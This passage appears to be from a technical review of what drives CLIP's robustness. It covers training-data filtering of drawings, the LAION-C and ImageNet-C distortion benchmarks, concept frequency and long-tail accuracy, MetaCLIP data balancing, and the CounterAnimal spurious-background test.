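| All six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

*(The six are ImageNet's own test photographs, ImageNet-V2 and the four shifted sets shown.)*

Removing close matches to the test sketches from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on them by only 5.4 points, to 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the reference test would score about 14% on the sketches. The choice of reference test is also unlikely to explain the remaining 30-point lead, because this CLIP model had trained on ImageNet's photographs too. They concluded that close matches contribute to CLIP's accuracy on sketches but are not the main cause.

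In a separate test, a model trained on only the 100 million LAION images most similar to the six test sets did about as well on those sets as one trained on all 200 million. Much of the web data therefore contributes little to these scores.

The filter still leaves some sketches in the training data. It deletes a sketch of a dog only if the sketch resembles a test image more closely than the most similar ImageNet image does. Less similar sketches of dogs may remain, as do most sketches of other things. The researchers acknowledged that drawings remained and noted that removing a whole style would require a reliable way to identify it.

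### Removing drawings altogether

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built such a filter in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to texture. Natural images, such as photographs and realistic computer graphics, have fine texture, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, have flat or simplified texture. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and used the rest to check the classifiers. They accepted an image as natural or as a rendition only at a confidence level where 98% of such decisions were correct on the validation images.

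This strict rule left 64% of the 200 million images unassigned. It produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

The classifiers also help explain the 2023 result. After filtering for all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the LAION images were still clear renditions, about 12 million in total. The unfiltered data contained nearly 16 million clear renditions, so the similarity filter kept about three quarters of them.

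The researchers then trained ViT-B/32 CLIP models on four datasets of about 57 million images each. They tested the models on photographs from five test sets and renditions from seven. The renditions came from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet, which includes paintings, clip art, infographics and quick drawings. Some test sets contained images of the wrong kind, so the researchers used their classifiers to remove these. The classifiers identified only about half of ImageNet-R as clear renditions.

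| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

*(Average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.)*

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rises slightly. This drop comes mainly from the missing renditions. The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, such as photographs combined with drawings, which might have taught the model about both styles, but models trained on the two mixtures do just as well using only images that the classifiers judged clear.

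The two filtering studies are consistent, because they left very different numbers of drawings in the training data. The similarity filter removed about a quarter of the clear renditions and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 12% of its original value. The style filter removed nearly all of them, and average accuracy on renditions was 55% lower than for the random sample. The percentages come from different test sets, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much. A CLIP model can evidently still recognize drawings without training on the ones most similar to the test images, provided that it trains on many others.

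On plots of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch accuracy against ordinary accuracy, the CLIP model trained only on photographs lies much closer to supervised ImageNet models than the other CLIP models do. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that web-scale training only appears to make models generalize to new styles. This refines Fang and colleagues' finding about the training distribution, because at least for drawings, the renditions in that distribution matter most. It also fits Feuer and colleagues' result that LAION images improved a label-trained classifier mainly on sketches and renditions.

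Training on photographs does help models recognize renditions, so "illusion" is somewhat too strong. When the researchers added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Some of what models learn from photographs therefore carries over to renditions, although adding renditions is much more efficient. Mixtures with comparable numbers of each gave the best overall results, but the study's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether there should be more photographs or more renditions.

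The experiment has other limits. The researchers did not check whether the photographs and renditions cover the same objects, so removing drawings may also have removed most examples of some classes. This is unlikely to explain the whole loss, since accuracy on photographs did not fall. The photograph classifier was only 95% precise on a separate test sample, so a few renditions probably remained, and the 17.8% may slightly overstate what a model can learn from photographs alone. Finally, the relative loss was stable from 4 million images to 57 million, the largest dataset tested, but applying it to CLIP's 400 million is an extrapolation.

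Neither filter changed accuracy much on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. All three consist of photographs, and the style filter left photographs in the training data. The similarity filter removed little, because LAION's closest matches to these test images are about as similar as ImageNet's. CLIP's effective robustness on unusual photographs therefore has a different source from its advantage on drawings. Training on web photographs is enough to produce this robustness, but neither study identifies which properties of the photographs matter.

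### Unseen combinations of class and style

A model might not need to train on sketches of every class. It could recognize a sketch of a dog without having seen one in training if it can combine what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of other things. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason CLIP still performed well after its training data was filtered, but they did not test it.

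*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examines this ability by systematically varying the training set. It distinguishes unseen combinations of class and style from styles missing entirely from the training data. CLIP needed training images in varied styles to succeed at either. This is consistent with the poor results of the model trained only on photographs.

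CLIP sometimes did worse on unseen combinations of class and style than on completely new styles, even though it had already encountered the style in those combinations. This is possibly because a model that sees sketches in training, but none of dogs, can learn that a sketch is probably not a dog. A few drawings of unrelated objects may therefore not be enough for CLIP to recognize drawings of other classes, and the accuracy that remained after similarity filtering may depend partly on drawings of the same classes that were less similar to the test images.

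### Distortions designed to be rare on the web

Drawings are a natural kind of image, and the web is full of them. Researchers can also create unfamiliar images by distorting photographs. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 distortions at five strengths to ImageNet's validation photographs, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression. For a model trained on clean photographs, most of these are new. *LAION-C* argues that they are not new to a model trained on the web, where blurred and heavily compressed pictures are common, and proposes six artificial distortions instead:

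- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different photograph of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, coloured line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
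- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five strengths. The researchers applied all 30 combinations to 273 photographs in each of 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair, for a total of 131,040 images. They tested 58 models, though not every analysis includes all of them.

They give three kinds of evidence that these images are further from LAION than those in ImageNet-C. Searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions easily turned up similar pictures. Models were also much less accurate on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. The third kind of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of two image collections. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors and Σ₁ and Σ₂ the covariance matrices, then

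distance = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With features from a CLIP model, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

The low accuracy is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, because the researchers chose distortions that challenged models in early trials. They also set the highest strengths so that either people or a ViT-B could only guess. The distance is more informative, but it describes whole collections, so LAION could contain hundreds of thousands of glitched pictures without its average features changing noticeably. The distortions are probably rare in LAION, but not necessarily absent.

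### Models and people on LAION-C

Nineteen people each classified 600 distorted images. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds in Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 experiments, and then had two seconds to choose a category. The table compares their results with those of some of the models.

| Model or observer | ImageNet | LAION-C average | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Checker-board | Shapes | Stickers |
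|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | 89.8 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| EVA-02, large | 90.1 | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, CLIP on LAION-2B | 88.6 | 54.8 | 53.0 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 77.4 | 52.2 | 20.8 |
| ViT-B/16, larger ImageNet | 85.5 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 62.0 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 17.6 |
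| ViT-B/32, CLIP on LAION-2B | 85.4 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 35.2 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 19.2 |
| EfficientNet-B3, ImageNet | 82.3 | 33.2 | 32.4 | 40.2 | 31.8 | 45.2 | 37.6 | 12.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.2 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Best person | – | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | – | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

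*(Accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score 6.25%. All the EVA, CLIP, ViT and ConvNeXt models were fine-tuned on ImageNet.)*

The EVA models, transformers trained by filling in hidden parts of images, had the highest averages. The best models roughly matched the best people on mosaics, glitched images and vertical lines, and beat them by 18 to 41 points on the other three distortions. Older networks such as ResNet-50 did far worse than people on every distortion.

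The close results are less certain than the large leads. Each person seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" is probably a combination of different people, each the best of about six on one distortion. Each person also seems to have seen only 300 images per distortion, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 6 points either way. These uncertainties are too small to explain the 41-point lead on geometric shapes.

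A model can be more accurate than people without recognizing objects the way people do. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and the researchers suspect that models use the background that is still visible. Kappa between models and people was no higher than in the 2021 data, although large differences in accuracy limit how high it can be.

The results are hard to interpret as a comparison between web-trained and supervised models. All the web-pretrained image classifiers in the table had also learned ImageNet's labels, and LAION-C consists of altered ImageNet photographs. The results therefore show how well models cope after both web pretraining and fine-tuning, not how well zero-shot CLIP would do.

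Web pretraining also coincides with larger and newer networks. The large CLIP models are nearly 40 points ahead of ResNet-50, but among base-sized models, a ViT-B/16 trained on the labels of the larger ImageNet collection averages 47.1%, ahead of the CLIP-pretrained ViT-B/32 (36.4%) and a CLIP-pretrained ConvNeXt-Base (42.3%). The comparison is not exact, because ViT-B/16 divides the image into smaller patches than ViT-B/32 does. Still, pretraining on 2 billion captioned images does not guarantee an advantage on these distortions.

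As with drawings, training on the distorted images themselves helped far more than training on a large collection of other pictures. When the researchers fine-tuned a huge CLIP-pretrained transformer on 336,000 ImageNet training photographs altered in the same six ways, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Many of the original errors were therefore avoidable, even though the images had lost much of their detail.

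### Zero-shot CLIP on ordinary distortions

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested the zero-shot case that LAION-C leaves out, but on ImageNet-C. It compared OpenAI's CLIP models with supervised models that have the same kind of image encoder.

| Image encoder | Ordinary images, supervised (%) | Ordinary images, CLIP (%) | Distorted images, supervised (%) | Distorted images, CLIP (%) | Share kept, supervised (%) | Share kept, CLIP (%) |
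|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 51 | 45 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 62.3 | 44.1 | 32.1 | 57 | 51 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 50.8 | 40.3 | 65 | 64 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 71 | 64 |

*(The last two columns are calculations: accuracy on distorted images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones.)*

Zero-shot CLIP is 10 to 16 points less accurate than the supervised models on the distorted images, but it is also 15 to 16 points less accurate on ordinary images, so the gap alone does not show that distortions harm it more. The supervised models keep a larger share of their accuracy, while CLIP loses slightly less on the logit scale used for effective robustness. Wang and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as having comparable effective robustness. CLIP therefore appears to have no general advantage on these distortions.

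Zero-shot CLIP does better than the supervised model on real drawings and artworks, but worse on photographs with artificially altered textures. With a ViT-B/16, CLIP scores 77.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 50.9% for the supervised version. On Stylized-ImageNet, CLIP scores 25.8% and the supervised version scores 36.4%. Training on art made by people evidently does not prepare CLIP for the altered textures.

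Zero-shot CLIP's predictions are also less stable. On ImageNet-P, which gradually alters images, for example by rotating them or adding noise, each of the four CLIP models changed its prediction about twice as often as its supervised counterpart.

One of their experiments tests shared weaknesses more directly. They changed 1,000 photographs slightly to mislead a supervised ResNet-152, altering each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and then tested other models on them. With a simple version of this attack, the supervised ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 54.4%, while the CLIP ResNet-50's fell only from 59.9% to 53.2%. ResNet-101 showed the same pattern, so the supervised ResNets shared more of the ResNet-152's weaknesses than CLIP models of the same architecture did. But the supervised and CLIP versions of ViT-B/32 both lost only about 2 points, so architecture also matters.

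This does not make CLIP safer against attacks in general. When the attack used the target model's own output scores, accuracy fell to about 30% for the CLIP ResNet-50 and about 58% for the supervised one.

### How the two benchmarks fit together

Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does poorly on ImageNet-C because its training data lack such distortions. The case for LAION-C depends on the opposite assumption, that web datasets contain them. Both could be partly right, since a web dataset could include distorted images but too few for a model to learn much from. The evidence for each view is indirect, because finding examples in LAION does not show how common they are, and CLIP's low accuracy does not show that OpenAI's unpublished dataset lacks them.

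The results for single distortions only partly support the idea that CLIP copes with whatever is common on the web. JPEG is a standard format for web pictures, but with strong JPEG compression all four zero-shot models were 18 to 21 points further behind the supervised ones than on ordinary images. Low contrast fits the idea better. Geirhos and colleagues had suspected that CLIP's training data contained many low-contrast pictures, and low contrast produced the smallest gap of all 15 distortions for three of the four encoders.

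Wang and colleagues also attribute part of CLIP's success on natural shifts to overlap with its training data. They removed test images that resembled pictures in a Flickr collection that CLIP's training set drew on. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNet-V2 but rose on Stylized-ImageNet. This evidence is weaker than that from the filtering studies, because Wang and colleagues did not retrain CLIP and the removed images may have been easier or harder than the rest.

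Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the models and tasks the two benchmarks used. The CLIP models in the LAION-C table score 85% to 89% on ordinary ImageNet after fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues' zero-shot models score 60% to 71%. LAION-C also uses 16 broad categories, whereas ImageNet-C normally requires models to pick the exact class out of 1,000.

CLIP's advantage may depend heavily on the number of classes. On Geirhos and colleagues' 17 sets of altered images, which use 16 categories, zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/32 was 15 points more accurate than a supervised ResNet-50. On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, the same two models differed by only about one point. The images also differ between the two benchmarks, but broad categories don't require the fine distinctions that zero-shot CLIP is weak at making.

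A direct test would score a CLIP model, both zero-shot and fine-tuned, and a supervised model of the same architecture on ImageNet-C and LAION-C, using the same 16 categories for both. If only the fine-tuned CLIP did well, ImageNet's labels would explain much of the difference. To test whether exposure to similar distortions explains the rest, researchers could remove blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures from LAION and retrain CLIP, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings. If the retrained model did much worse on ImageNet-C but not on LAION-C, that would support the view that web-trained models do well on common distortions because they have trained on them.

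## Classes that are rare in the training data

ImageNet has roughly the same number of training photographs for each of its 1,000 classes, about 1,280 on average. Web collections are far less even. In Fang and colleagues' labelled part of YFCC, classes ranged from one photograph to over 280,000. A supervised ImageNet model therefore trains on about as many pictures of an obscure fungus as of T-shirts, while a CLIP model trains on far more pictures of T-shirts than of the fungus. If CLIP does badly on things that are rarely pictured on the web, it should get some images wrong that a supervised ImageNet model gets right, even among ordinary photographs.

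### Frequency and zero-shot accuracy

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in several web datasets. Most of the concepts are class names from 17 classification tests, including ImageNet. To search the captions, they reduced words to their base forms and counted a multi-word name as present if all its words appeared in the same caption. They searched the images with RAM++, a tagging network that estimates the probability that an image shows each concept, and accepted only probabilities above 0.7. An image-caption pair counted towards a concept only if both searches found the concept.

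They required both because captions often do not describe their images. The image and caption shared no concept in 5% of LAION-400M's pairs and 36% of YFCC-15M's. More than two thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the datasets' size. Concept counts also correlated strongly between datasets (0.63 to 0.97), so different web collections largely lack the same concepts.

The researchers then compared these counts with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count n:

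accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here b is the number of percentage points gained when a concept becomes ten times more frequent. The table gives average accuracy by count. CC-3M and CC-12M are the 3-million and 12-million versions of Conceptual Captions.

| Training data and image encoder | None found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Average gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
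| CC-3M, ViT-B/16 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 | 9.1 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 10.5 |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 6.2 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 | 5.9 |

*(Accuracy in percent. The last column is a calculation over the three steps from 1–10 to 1,000–10,000.)*

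If the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M recognizes 60% of the photographs of a class with 2,000 matching pairs, the relation predicts about 54% for a class with 200 pairs and 48% for one with 20. Raising the 200-pair class to 60% would take 1,800 more pairs, and raising it by the same amount again would take another 18,000. This growth in the data required is the "exponential data" of the title. The straight line is an approximation, since this model's accuracy rises by 5 points between the two lowest counts and 9 between the two highest.

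A concept with a count of zero may still appear in the training data. The models trained on LAION-400M recognized 52% and 60% of the images of concepts for which the search had found no matches, about the same as for concepts with one to ten matches. Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are noisy and miss cases.

They also checked whether frequent concepts do better only because the training data contain closer matches to their test images. Using Mayilvahanan and colleagues' method, they removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a 200-million-image version of LAION. Accuracy was lower after this removal, but it was still higher for more frequent concepts. Accuracy also rose with frequency in a model trained on 30 million artificial image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts.

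Neither check changes the frequency of a concept while keeping its difficulty the same. The rarest concepts include many bird species, aircraft models and plants, which would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of training images. This difficulty probably accounts for some of the slope.

Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts. All 40 CLIP models they tried were 12 to 37 points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, for example, scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on Let It Wag!. This comparison also lacks a supervised model trained on equal numbers of images per class, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from rarity.

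### Supervised and CLIP models on equally uneven data

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, compared CLIP with supervised classifiers, training both on data in which some classes had more images than others. They measured the rank correlation between a class's number of training images and the model's accuracy on it. A value of 1 means that the model is always more accurate on more frequent classes, and 0 means there is no such tendency. They also correlated the number of training images with how often the model chose each class. ImageNet's test set has 50 photographs per class, so a model that chooses frequent classes more often is biased towards them.

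Both correlations were lower for CLIP than for supervised classifiers trained on labelled subsets of web datasets, and lower still for CLIP models trained on more data. To find out why, the researchers trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet-Captions and on LAIONet, a set of 3.26 million LAION images whose captions match ImageNet classes. They gave both kinds of model the same image alterations and the same form of class vector.

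Captions explained part of the difference between CLIP and supervised models. Among models trained on Flickr text, those given titles, descriptions and tags together were more accurate and depended less on class frequency than those given only some of this text. Fuller text is also more likely to name the class, which may explain part of the gain. But even a CLIP model trained on sentences made from class names was much less biased in its predictions than a supervised model, so the wording of captions cannot explain all of the difference.

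The researchers traced the rest to the number of classes the loss compares at each step. When a supervised model trains on a photograph of a goose, the softmax loss raises the score of "goose" and lowers the scores of all 999 other classes, each in proportion to the probability the model gave it. In a dataset of 450,000 images, the loss raises the score of a class with ten photographs ten times per pass and lowers it almost 450,000 times. The model learns to choose that class rarely, which fits the training data but lowers the model's accuracy on that class in a test where all classes are equally common.

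CLIP's loss compares an image only with the captions in the same batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions covers about 600 classes, and a batch from the web covers a far smaller share of the web's concepts. A rare class is usually missing from the batch, so images of other classes do not push its score down.

To test this, Wen and colleagues made the supervised loss work similarly, comparing only the classes present in the batch at each training step, plus randomly drawn classes if needed to reach a chosen number. This reduced the bias to about the level of the CLIP model trained on class-name sentences. Around 100 classes per step worked best and also improved accuracy. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because one change to the loss removed most of the difference without adding any captions.

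This also fits the earlier finding that contrastive and supervised networks make largely the same errors when both are trained on ImageNet images. ImageNet's classes are balanced, which leaves little frequency bias for the loss to reduce.

The method also helped DINO, which assigns images to 65,536 learned categories during training. DINO averaged 56.7% over 12 other classification datasets when trained on LAIONet, compared with 60.8% when trained on ImageNet. Wen and colleagues report that using only 16,384 of the categories at each step raised the LAIONet average to 60.0%.

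Class imbalance can still harm CLIP. With 450,000 training images in each case, CLIP depended more on class frequency when the LAIONet images kept their uneven class sizes than when the researchers matched those sizes to ImageNet-Captions. More varied images within each class and a larger training set each reduced this dependence. CLIP also benefited from images of things outside ImageNet's classes, which a classifier with only ImageNet's labels could not use.

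In the most extreme test, the researchers cut rare classes to a single training image or none. A CLIP model trained from scratch failed on these classes. A version with OpenAI's pretrained text encoder did much better, but that encoder had learned from 400 million captions, which probably mentioned many of them. Giving a supervised model class vectors from the same encoder helped little until the researchers also limited the classes it compared at each step.

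These results are compatible with those of Udandarao and colleagues. CLIP is more accurate on common concepts than on rare ones, but the accuracy of a supervised classifier trained on equally uneven data depends more on frequency. Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy is lower on rare classes on average, but varies widely between individual classes. Averaging over many concepts hides that variation, so a model's average accuracy can rise smoothly with frequency even when the correlation across individual classes is weak.

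The slopes in the table also support the finding about scale. With the same ViT-B/16 encoder, accuracy is 9 or 10 points higher for each tenfold increase in frequency for the two Conceptual Captions datasets, and 6 points higher for LAION-400M. However, the two studies measure slightly different things, because a rank correlation shows how consistently accuracy rises with frequency, not how steeply.

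### How many ImageNet errors rarity explains

In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) counted the captions that mention each ImageNet class by name or synonym. They used a language model to discard captions in which the word meant something else, such as captions about a "tiger shark" for the class "tiger". They then used ViT-B/32 CLIP models to compare the 200 rarest classes with the other 800.

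| Training data | Method | Other 800 classes (%) | Rarest 200 classes (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | usual class names | 64.8 | 55.2 | 9.6 |
| LAION-400M | most frequent synonyms | 65.4 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| LAION-400M | synonyms and retrieved images | 67.8 | 58.9 | 8.9 |
| LAION-2B | usual class names | 68.0 | 61.0 | 7.0 |
| LAION-2B | most frequent synonyms | 68.2 | 61.6 | 6.6 |
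| LAION-2B | synonyms and retrieved images | 69.8 | 64.8 | 5.0 |

With the usual class names, the LAION-400M model gets 37.1% of all test photographs wrong. If it did as well on the rarest 200 classes as on the others, its error rate would fall to 35.2%, so about 95% of its errors would remain. The calculation ignores differences in frequency among the other 800 classes, which could explain more of the errors. Still, rarity seems to explain only a small part of CLIP's ImageNet errors.

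Accuracy on individual classes follows their frequency only loosely. More than ten ImageNet classes have an accuracy below 10%, including the night snake, one of the rarest in LAION. Yet Wen and colleagues found 29 classes with fewer than ten matching captions in YFCC-15M, and a CLIP model trained on that dataset recognized at least half of the photographs in 12 of those classes. "Potter's wheel" had one matching caption and an accuracy of 72%.

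The average accuracy over these 29 classes is 48%. Udandarao and colleagues report that three public CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M score only 32% to 38% on all of ImageNet. Some of the 29 classes are probably less rare than they seem, because captions may describe the object in other words. The accuracy for each class is also imprecise, because it is measured on only 50 test photographs.

Confusion between similar classes appears to matter more when the training set is large. Wen and colleagues found that in the features of models trained on 12 to 15 million images, classes with low accuracy were poorly separated from most others. In models trained on at least 400 million images, the low-accuracy classes were close only to a few very similar ones. More training data may not resolve all of these confusions, since some ImageNet classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", overlap.

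Rare classes also tend to be difficult. In LAION-400M, frequent ImageNet classes include T-shirts and mobile phones, while the barn spider and several fungi are among the rarest. This fits Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' suspicion that web frequency helps explain why CLIP is stronger on human-made objects than on natural classes. A more direct test would check whether a class's web frequency predicts the accuracy gap between CLIP and a supervised ImageNet model, because the supervised model's accuracy would show which classes are hard even with balanced data.

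### Missing images and missing names

Zero-shot CLIP can fail on a class because its training data had too few pictures of that class, or because the captions usually used a different name for it. "Cash machine" is an ImageNet class, for example, but "ATM" is ten times more frequent in LAION's captions. Parashar and colleagues separated the two causes by replacing each class name with its most frequent synonym, without changing the model.

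On ImageNet, replacing the class names with synonyms raised the LAION-400M model's accuracy on the rarest classes by only 1.0 point, and the gap between these and the other classes hardly changed. The original ImageNet names were already good, because OpenAI had spent a year refining them. Across nine datasets, the synonyms raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points on rare classes and 2.1 on the others. Unfamiliar names therefore cause some errors on rare classes, but few on ImageNet.

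Parashar and colleagues also retrieved 500 LAION images per class, trained a linear classifier on them, and combined it with the zero-shot classifier. This balanced the final classifier's training data without adding new images or changing the encoder. Accuracy on ImageNet's rare classes rose to 58.9%, but accuracy on the other classes rose almost as much. Most of the gap therefore has some cause other than the class names or an unbalanced final classifier. The image features may be weaker for rare classes, or these classes may be harder.

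A familiar object can also appear in a rare combination. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on artificial images that each showed an ImageNet object with something else. For two concepts A and B, the 2025 study measured how much more often captions mention them together than their separate frequencies would predict:

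PMI = log( P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) )

Accuracy on the ImageNet object rose with this measure (correlation 0.99, accuracy gap 18%). Because the measure adjusts for how common each concept is by itself, the result suggests that the frequency of single classes doesn't fully explain how CLIP depends on its training data.

### Balancing concepts in web data

OpenAI limited the imbalance in CLIP's data by capping the number of image-text pairs per search query. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023) introduced MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of this method that matches web captions against a list of concepts and selects a more balanced subset. The paper reports that a ViT-B trained on 400 million pairs selected this way reached 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's CLIP. Both datasets limit frequent concepts, so this difference is not evidence that balancing helps.

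MetaCLIP's cap on the number of samples per query does not add images for classes that are rare on the web. Parashar and colleagues examined MetaCLIP's counts and found that more than half of its 500,000 queries had fewer than 50 samples. Some queries overlap, such as "sneaker" and "running shoes", so the concept they share can still dominate the data. Images collected for one query also show other things. For example, a picture of a keyboard often includes a mouse. Wen and colleagues found that MetaCLIP's data was more balanced than other web datasets but still extremely uneven.

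The results on Let It Wag! suggest at most a modest benefit. A ViT-L/14 trained on MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs scores 52.8% on these rare concepts, compared with 46.6% for the same encoder trained on LAION-400M. The MetaCLIP model is also 3.5 points better on ImageNet. Among larger CLIP models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. At that rate, the ImageNet improvement would account for about 5.5 of the 6.2 points. The comparison also favours MetaCLIP, because Udandarao and colleagues chose the concepts for their rarity in LAION-400M.

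A ViT-L/14 trained on MetaCLIP's larger dataset and one trained on DataComp both score 79.2% on ImageNet, but on the rare concepts the MetaCLIP model scores 57.5% and the DataComp model 63.0%. Balancing by caption is therefore not enough for the best results on rare concepts.

*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) tested showing a CLIP-type model the rare concepts in LAION-400M more often during training. This model was more accurate on rare ImageNet classes than a standard version that processed twice as many samples, and almost as accurate on common ones. This is better evidence that frequency affects accuracy than a correlation across concepts, because the experiment changed the frequency. Some frequent classes still had low accuracy.

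There is less evidence on newer vision-language models. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL tended to recognize an emotion better if its name was more common in books. Word counts from books are only a rough substitute for the models' training data, and the test covered only emotions, so it provides little information about rare objects.

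## Animals on unusual backgrounds

Even a class that is common in web data can appear there mostly in one setting. A model that relies on snow to recognize polar bears, for instance, may fail on one standing on grass. If models trained on ImageNet and models trained on web data learn to rely on different backgrounds, they should have trouble with different settings.

The usual distribution-shift tests are a poor way to find out whether CLIP-type models and supervised ImageNet models fail on different images, because several of them target weaknesses of ImageNet models. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, while ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R favour models trained on drawings. A CLIP-type model could have equally serious weaknesses that these tests miss.

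### A test chosen by CLIP's errors

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal to look for such weaknesses. They took animal names from ImageNet's classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed photographs that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, or in which the animal was largely hidden or too small. Then they sorted the rest by background, using 14 labels such as water, snow, grass and road.

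The researchers chose the backgrounds using a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, which classified the photographs zero-shot among all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the single template "A photo of <object label>." They kept an animal if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the animal's "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed its "hard" group. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model correctly classified 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, it correctly classified 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

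To check whether the hard backgrounds are unusual on the web, the researchers searched LAION-5B for each class name and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. The easy background was more common than the hard one for 36 of the 44 classes in their table. For polar bears, they counted 17 pictures with snow and one with grass. The arctic fox was an exception, with 23 on snow and 26 on grass. Many of the counts are very small, so they are only rough evidence that the hard backgrounds are unusual.

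| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CLIP on LAION-400M (chose the backgrounds) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's CLIP | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's CLIP | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's CLIP | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
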